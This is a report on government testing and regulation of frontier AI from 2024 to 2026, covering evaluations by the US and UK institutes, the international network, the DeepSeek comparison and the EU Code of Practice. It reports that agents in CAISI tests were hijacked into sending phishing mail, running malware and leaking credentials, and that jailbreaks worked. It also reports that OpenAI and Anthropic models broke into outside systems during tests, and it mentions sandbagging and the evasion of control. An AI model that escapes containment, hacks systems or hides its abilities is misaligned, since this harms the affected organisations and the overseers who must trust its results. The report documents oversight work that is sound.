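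The main scores come from two NIST technical reports. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* compares the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* compares o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
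| Cyber: 40 public competition challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber: tasks for a technical non-expert (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber: tasks for an apprentice with 1–3 years' experience (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

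Many of these differences are too small to mean much. The standard error of a score is roughly how much the score might change if the testers had picked other tasks of the same kind. For a model that solves a share *p* of *N* tasks, it is about √(p(1 − p)/N). AISI had 14 apprentice tasks in the Sonnet test, so the newer Sonnet's score of 36 per cent had a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The newer Sonnet solved five tasks, and the older one solved four, or 29 per cent.

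The clearest advance was o1's result on the American cyber challenges, where it solved 18 and the best comparison models solved 14. The standard errors are again around 8 percentage points, but o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did, which is harder to attribute to luck. o1's score on the British apprentice tasks is unclear, because US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give 46 per cent in the summary of their report on o1 and 36 per cent in the results section. NIST also gives the lower figure.

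The cyber tests did show the limits of the models' abilities. In the original competition, 16 of the 40 American challenges had taken more than 75 minutes for the first human team to solve, and no model solved any of these 16 in either round of testing. AISI's staff also tried helping Sonnet with tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. In one, the model had to redirect a network's users to a false address. It found all the devices on the network and drew up a correct plan, but could not carry it out even with a human operator guiding it.

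Halving Sonnet's budget from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point, so a bigger budget would probably have helped it little. But o1 kept solving new challenges at message counts where the other models had levelled off. Testers working to a deadline have to set a limit, and that limit is therefore more likely to make them underestimate what a model like o1 can do.

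In biology, CAISI used five sets of multiple-choice questions on practical research. Sonnet did worse than human experts on laboratory protocols, cloning and scientific figures, and about as well on tables. It slightly outperformed them on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools for handling such data. o1's scores were generally similar to those of the best comparison models. CAISI also made some of the sequence questions open-ended, and most models did worse on these. That suggests the multiple-choice format had inflated their scores, although o1 lost many marks for answers that were off by one, such as 380 where the key had 379.

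The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, found the Sonnet results alarming. Its *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* pointed to the model's performance with biology tools and the weakness of its safeguards. The published results support the concern about safeguards more strongly. CAISI got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, and AISI did so routinely with a mixture of public and private ones. In biology, Sonnet beat the experts on only one of the five sets of questions, and none of the sets covered weapons. AISI had also run biology tests but did not publish the findings, so outsiders could not determine whether the concern about biology was justified.

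When US AISI tested o1, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed transcripts of the cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Independent testers outside government rarely have that kind of help. The early version of the model that OpenAI supplied often made errors when using tools, and the testers had to build in ways for it to recover. US AISI and UK AISI warned that a version better suited to tools might do better on many of the tests. The early version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, and the institutes published no safeguard tests for it.

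Both reports warn against treating the results as a judgment of whether a model is safe or fit for release. The institutes had limited time, used simple agents and spent far less than paying people to do the tasks would have cost, so the scores are more likely to be too low than too high.

### The Network and its first joint test

The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, the day after the institutes published the Sonnet results. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, which served as chair. Most of them had backed the Bletchley statement on testing. Germany and Italy had also backed it but now took part only through the EU, while Kenya was new to the group.

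The network had been planned since the spring, when techUK (2024) described a partnership between the British and Canadian institutes as part of the effort to build it. In their mission statement, which created no legal duties, the members said they wanted a common technical understanding of AI risks and of how to reduce them. They would work on research, testing and guidance, and help countries at all stages of development to take part.

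The members also issued a joint statement on risk assessment, in which they agreed that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. The statement does not set a tolerable level of risk, which the ministers in Seoul had wanted to define by the following February. Two institutes could therefore aim for all six qualities and still disagree about whether a model was too dangerous to release.

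Only the last of the six, reproducibility, had already been tried in practice. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has open weights, so they did not need a company's permission. They tested general academic knowledge, ability in different languages, and "closed-domain" hallucination, which is when a model makes up facts while answering from a text it has been given. The aim was to find out how well several institutes could test the same model together, and none of the three topics was a dangerous capability.

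They found that small differences in method, or in how testers had optimised the model to run, could change the results. Optimising often means storing a model's parameters with fewer digits, which saves memory and makes the model run faster but can alter its answers. Two institutes testing the same model can therefore be running slightly different versions of it. The wording of the instructions and the rules for deciding what counts as an answer can also affect the results.

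The reports on Sonnet and o1 show how large such effects can be, even within one institute. In November CAISI gave the upgraded Sonnet 57 per cent on nine tasks that involved improving machine learning models. A month later, Sonnet scored at most 49 per cent on the same tasks, as that was the best result among the models compared with o1. Between the two tests, CAISI had raised the limit from 60 messages to 100, doubled the number of attempts and changed the rules for submitting an answer. AISI's figure for Sonnet on the apprentice cyber tasks rose from 36 per cent to 46 after the number of those tasks went from 14 to 13.

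These shifts are as big as most of the gaps between models in the table above. A government that relies on a partner's result therefore needs the partner's exact set-up as well as the score, so that it can tell whether a difference comes from the model or from the way it was tested. The Network ran larger joint tests in 2025.

Critics at the time thought the Network's mandate was too loose and its resources too limited. The think tank CSIS wanted the members to decide what their cooperation was for and how it would work. The members included both advisory bodies and a regulator, and their budgets differed widely. The US Congress had set aside up to $10 million for CAISI in 2024, while Britain's taskforce had started with £100 million. Some members did not yet have an institute. South Korea opened its own a week after the meeting, and Australia announced one only a year later.

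The Network also depended heavily on its American chair, CAISI, since most of the models worth testing came from American companies. CAISI existed because of Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump had promised to repeal. Trump won the presidential election two weeks before the members met.

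## 2025: National bodies multiply and turn towards security

In January 2025, the same week he revoked Biden's executive order, President Trump ordered a 180-day review of everything federal agencies had done under it, to find obstacles to American dominance in AI. The review put the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, at risk. Congress had never written the institute into law, and Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes it as a temporary agency.

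In the same week, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek said the final training run of V3, the model on which R1 was built, had cost $5.6 million. GPT-4 had cost OpenAI about $100 million, but the comparison understates DeepSeek's spending because its figure excludes the experiments before the final run. Investors were alarmed anyway, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January. American officials now had a second reason to test models, which was to find out how far ahead of China their own companies were.

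The third AI summit opened in Paris two weeks later. Its main product was a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI. China signed it, but the United States and Britain, the two governments that had done the most testing, did not. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech that too much regulation could kill the industry.

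### Britain changes a name, America changes a mandate

Three days after the summit, at the Munich Security Conference, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks the institute would work on. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

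Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he added that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. That is only partly true. When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI. But the results AISI published in May 2024 covered cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy and safeguards. Ministers therefore dropped that broader aim but kept the tests AISI was best known for. Kyle's statement also kept a concern that the press release had left out, that the models themselves might be dangerous even without people misusing them.

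The American change came on 3 June and went deeper. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for too long. The Department of Commerce gave CAISI six tasks:

1. Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards.
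2. Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical ones.
3. Compare American AI with that of adversaries, and track the use of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
4. Look for security holes, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems.
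5. Develop tests and carry them out with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office.
6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and help to secure US dominance of international AI standards.

The first, second and fifth tasks were similar to the institute's work in 2024. Its duties under the official founding text of November 2023, which Brookings quotes, included working on standards for safety, security and testing, and providing places where researchers could evaluate emerging risks. They also included finding ways to authenticate AI-generated content and to "address known impacts", neither of which is among the six new tasks. The work on rival countries' models was a new formal duty. So was the sixth task, under which a testing body must argue against other governments'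 rules, including those of countries it tests with.

Bias largely stayed on the American agenda, but its meaning changed. Wired had reported that staff had been told to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in models, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. The six tasks do not mention this priority.

CAISI continued to test models. It renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new policy, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none.

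### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first major work under the new mandate on 30 September 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan had told it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and it started with three from DeepSeek: R1, the later version R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies.

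NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35 per cent less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper model as GPT-5-mini.

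DeepSeek's models did worse in the security tests. One set covered *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

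CAISI also asked the models about politics, a subject no government test in 2024 had covered. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The test used 190 questions, according to iHLS, a security news site.

CAISI's security results are probably right in direction, since Enkrypt AI had already found R1 more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and dangerous chemical and biological content. The other comparisons need more care. CAISI compared DeepSeek with the best American model on performance, but with a small, cheap one on cost. Each comparison is reasonable by itself, but a customer can't get the best model's performance at the small model's price.

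The jailbreak figures are for the models as their developers supplied them. DeepSeek's models have open weights, so a determined criminal does not need a jailbreak. CAISI made this point in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. The gap between 94 and 8 per cent is therefore most useful to a business choosing a model for its customers, and much less useful to a security agency judging what a capable attacker could do.

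In the political test, "four times as many" means little without the number of narratives the American models repeated, and the test looked for only one government's narratives. Results can also depend on the language of the question. In a later evaluation with more questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese developer, agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7 per cent in English.

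Lutnick said the findings showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", although the only foreign models CAISI had tested were DeepSeek's. CAISI has orders to promote American AI and therefore an interest in such a result, so readers abroad will discount it. CAISI's later work gives some reason not to discount its findings too heavily. When it tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it first reproduced one of the developer's own benchmark results to make sure that a faulty set-up was not lowering the model's scores. It estimated that the leading Chinese models were about eight months behind the leading American ones. It also reported that GLM-5.2 looked harder to hijack and jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, a result that does not support the claim that Chinese AI is insecure.

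### Ten bodies compared

While the two oldest bodies changed their names, other countries founded bodies of their own. France and India announced theirs in January 2025, and Australia followed in November. The table shows ten national bodies as of December 2026, with the year in brackets for older figures.

| Body | Founded | Host | Budget | Staff | Legal power over developers | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
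| UK: AISI | November 2023 | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | £240m from the 2025 Spending Review; £120m more announced in October 2026 | About 100 | None | Testing models and safeguards; research on reducing risks |
| US: CAISI (now CAISSI) | November 2023 | Department of Commerce, within NIST | Up to $10m a year | Under a third of AISI's | None | Testing for national security risks; comparing US and Chinese models; voluntary standards |
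| EU: AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | Unknown | Over 125 (2025) | Can demand information and impose sanctions | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development | C$50m over five years (2024) | Unknown | None | Funding and carrying out safety research |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Several ministries, within a state IT agency | Unknown | Unknown | None | Guides to evaluation; standards |
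| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Ministry of Science and ICT, within a state research institute | Unknown | Unknown | None | Evaluation and safety research |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital ministry, within a university centre | Unknown | Unknown | None | Test methods; leading joint tests |
| France: INESIA | January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Unknown | Unknown | None | Coordinating existing state laboratories and agencies |
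| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025, opened 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9m (2025) | Unknown | None | Testing, and advice to regulators |
| India: AI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and IT | Unknown | Unknown | None | Research through a network of universities |

Press reports often compare Britain's £360 million with America's $10 million, as a New York Times article in The Indian Express did in spring 2026. The British figure is hard to trace. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* gives the official 2025 award as £240 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a further £120 million, which brings the total to £360 million. But the government announced the additional money in October 2026, months after the £360 million figure appeared in the press, so the match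 looks like a coincidence.

The £360 million must be a total for several years, while the American figure is for one. The Spending Review set budgets for three to four years, so £240 million comes to between £60 million and £80 million a year. That fits Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), which puts the British budget at about eight times the American one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. Both are far below the 48 to 1 ratio of the headline figures.

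The American figure is more reliable. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress, lists $10 million for CAISI out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the congressional statement accompanying the budget, which says "up to" $10 million, so the figure is a ceiling. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous years, while the number of models and the cost of testing them grew. A bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis would double its budget. Its sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year.

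The United States, which has most of the frontier developers, spends a fraction of what Britain spends on testing their models. Money also limits whom these bodies can hire. AISI pays up to £145,000 outside its senior leadership, and some of its staff turned down pay packages worth millions to work there.

### Tests across languages, and tests of agents

The Network continued its joint tests throughout this period. The first, in 2024, had shown that small differences in set-up could change a score. Singapore led the second, in time for the Paris summit, to check whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Testers put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They requested help with violent and non-violent crime, invasion of privacy and theft of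 intellectual property, and used a further set of prompts to try to jailbreak the models.

The participants' joint report found that the safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. An AI model and human reviewers both judged the answers, and the AI judge's reliability also varied. Judges can disagree, for example, about whether a reply is safe if it opens with a refusal but later gives useful advice. The participants concluded that testers should adapt prompts to the local culture instead of translating them word for word, test the AI judge's instructions for weaknesses before relying on it, and give human reviewers clearer rules. Without these steps, a country may conclude that a model is less safe in its own language when the problem is the translation of the prompts.

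The third test, in July 2025, focused on agents. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the half on cybersecurity. The testers ran open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. Because agent testing was so new, they aimed to study the testing methods rather than rank the models.

Agents are hard to test because the final result may not show what caused it. An agent that does not leak a password may have refused to, or it may have used a tool wrongly and never reached the file. Both results count as safe in the score, but the second agent will become dangerous as soon as someone fixes the tool. Testers need to read the record of what the agent did, in whatever language it was working in, which takes far more time than marking an answer.

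Nine of the Network's ten members took part in both exercises. The only member not listed as a participant was the United States, which had helped run the first test and then chaired the group.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Another reason to drop "AI Safety Institutes" was that neither the British nor the American body still had "safety" in its name, and the EU's AI Office had never been an institute.

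Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same meeting. It helps shape a common approach to measurement, but the role gives it no authority over the other members or access to their models. According to NIST, the Network has since published a list of key practices and open questions. An American administration hostile to international regulation can cooperate on measurement without agreeing to any rules, and the Network's new name describes only that kind of work.

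### Two readings of the change

Critics thought the change narrowed the institute's scope. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, as saying that Britain appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The AI Now Institute objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), arguing that frontier models have vulnerabilities that make them a risk in military use.

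*Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) argues that the US body serving as industry's main contact in government has moved away from working with academics and civil society, but traces this narrowing to the Biden years. When NIST was setting up the body in 2023, it proposed a working group on society and technology, which then became one on safety and security.

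Others thought the bodies had to be renamed to survive. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), a Harvard commentator, saw the same commitment to standards but a different emphasis. Obernolte said that the American body had had "many of the same functions" under both presidents, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The OECD's policy database describes the British change as a broader mandate, covering both safety and security.

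AISI's work on loss of control has not shrunk, although the critics' view implies that all work outside crime and national security should have. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that in March 2026 AISI was still studying whether models could evade human control. It was also supporting a fund of up to £27 million for research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AISI has also published research on whether chatbots can change people's political opinions.

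The critics have a better case on social harms. In a Commons debate in May 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's testing before release had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The new remit is not solely to blame, because AISI could not have stopped the release under the old one either. Bias is the clearest loss, since ministers said outright that AISI would not focus on it and left it to other parts of government.

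On the more hopeful reading, CAISI would survive, companies would keep giving it models and Washington would stay in the Network. All three have happened, and the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously. But CAISI still has little influence. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer compared the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

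## 2025–2026: Risk management becomes a defined procedure

After the Seoul summit, each company wrote its own rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a common procedure, the Safety and Security chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers every step from listing risks to reporting accidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the EU AI Act, the law on which the code is based.

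### What the Code adds to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models carry *systemic risk*. Such a risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU market, and can spread through the many products that use one model. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries this risk. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. It does not specify what makes an evaluation adequate or how many days a developer has to report an incident.

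The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in this detail with ten commitments, written by independent experts whom the Commission had appointed nine months earlier. The Code is voluntary, and a company can comply with the Act in some other way. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, but a company that signs knows in advance what evidence the AI Office will look for.

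Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, and the first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer. The Act applies to all of these developers if they offer their models in the EU, whether or not they signed. Meta also has its own risk framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares it and the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI with the Code.

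The drafters assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, including many no longer at the frontier. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, or at least give developers a quick way to contest it.

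### From a list of risks to a decision

A company first writes a *framework*, a document that explains how it will manage systemic risk, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The company must then complete the full procedure at least once before a model goes on the market. During development, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen beforehand, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount.

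Every company that signs has to assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes an attack or accident much easier to cause, or much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

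The company must also look for other systemic risks, and the examples it has to consider include discrimination and child sexual abuse material. The European procedure therefore still covers social harms that have become less prominent in the British and American mandates, though it gives them less weight than the four named risks.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In a cyber scenario, an unskilled criminal group might use the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, write code to exploit it and demand a ransom. The company traces the steps in each scenario so its testers know what to look for. Without a scenario, a good score on a cyber test is hard to interpret because nobody has specified which attack the model's abilities would make possible.

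The Code's testing rules address several weaknesses of the 2024 tests. The Code treats 20 business days as suitable for testing most risks with most methods. Testers should get the model version with the fewest safeguards and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. They have to match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the scenario and use methods that make sandbagging less likely.

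The company must also bring in outside evaluators who have no financial or management ties to it. If it can't find qualified ones, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, it may go ahead without them but must treat its own results as less certain.

A company can skip much of this work if its new model is no more capable than a *safe reference model*. Any model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as one, even if it never went through the procedure, provided the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This saves effort on minor releases, but some comparisons therefore rest on a model whose safety the company has assumed.

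Next, the company estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. It may express these estimates in numbers, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or in words such as "moderate" and "critical".

The company decides whether the risk is acceptable by using *risk tiers* from its own framework. Each tier is a measurable capability threshold. For cyber offence, one tier might be the ability to take over a poorly defended network unaided, and the next the ability to take over a well-defended one. For each of the four named risks, the framework must include at least one tier that the model has not reached, so the company always knows what the next warning sign would be. The framework also describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

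A model that falls just short of a tier may still need that tier's safeguards. The company has to leave a safety margin because the model's abilities may improve after the test, the test may not have revealed its full abilities, and users may find ways around the safeguards. The company itself decides the size of the margin.

The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers development as well as use, so a company could in principle have to stop working on an unreleased model.

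The Code does not set a tier, a probability or an amount of damage that applies to every company. Two companies could test equally capable models, measure them against differently worded tiers and reach opposite decisions while both following the Code. Each would, however, have to justify its decision to an authority that can demand the evidence, which the Seoul commitments did not require. METR (2025), a testing organisation formerly called ARC Evals, has published a template framework based mainly on the chapter, which should make it easier for smaller companies to produce comparable documents.

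### Safeguards, reports and deadlines

The Code requires safeguards to hold up when users try to defeat them. Its examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse requests, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and giving access first to vetted customers. For security, a company must plan for threats that include a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to its systems. The company does not have to secure a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

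The company explains its decision to the AI Office in a *Model Report*. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compared these reports to system cards, the documents that companies already publish with new models. But the Model Report goes to a regulator and has to contain more than a company might choose to publish. It includes:

1. A detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold.
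2. The results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each.
3. A comparison of the risks with the safeguards in place and with the model performing at its full ability.
4. Any available reports from outside evaluators.
5. An outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

Readers can use the random samples as a small check on whether a low score came from a broken tool.

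The company should give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The Code does not create a licence, because the Office has no set period in which to object before release. The Office might not see the full report until customers have been using the model for three weeks. For its most capable models, a company normally updates the report at least every six months.

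After a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

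A company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The first report describes what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it, but the analysis of the underlying cause can come later. While the incident is unresolved, the company reports again at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

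The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that monitors its models poorly will therefore learn of incidents late and can still meet the deadlines. To help prevent this, the Code requires companies to monitor their models and to check press reports, social media and incident databases.

### The first months of enforcement

The duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

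The AI Office can now demand technical documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Office also has help from a panel of 60 independent experts and has set up a tool for whistleblowers. The Code's drafters had recommended a dedicated whistleblower channel a year earlier.

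The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that companies had received them, so the date of 29 August in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* is too late. Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One set, on security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

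These requests come before any formal investigation, and the Commission did not name the companies that received them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself. In extreme cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. But in September the Commission was still building secure environments for its own tests, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Despite its legal powers, it still relied mainly on the companies for information.

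OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If so, reporting deadlines that depend on a company being aware of an incident won't alone give the Commission a full picture.

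The AI Office sent both companies more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*.

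Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company, but it could fine each up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

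A case could depend on whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that arise from development as well as from sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

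Both companies signed the Code, which commits them to managing risks and reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. That makes it awkward for them to argue that testing is outside their responsibilities. Signing doesn't settle the legal question, because a voluntary code cannot extend the law. A company could break a promise in the Code without breaking the Act.

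In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called on EU leaders to support full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies declare, such as their compute use and test results. The second demand seems more urgent, because under the Code the company defines the tiers, runs most of the tests and writes the report. A regulator that can't repeat the tests can check the company's reasoning much better than the facts behind it. The drafters had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people for similar reasons.

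### Three other procedures

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published as a second draft in January 2025, covers some of the same topics. It recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, address it before deployment, respond to misuse afterwards and be open about what they have done. The guidance is voluntary and covers only deliberate misuse, not harm that a model causes without being told to.

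The G7 countries instead agreed on a code of conduct, through the Hiroshima Process in October 2023, with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire on subjects including how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Readers can compare companies' practices, but the OECD does not decide whether those practices are good enough.

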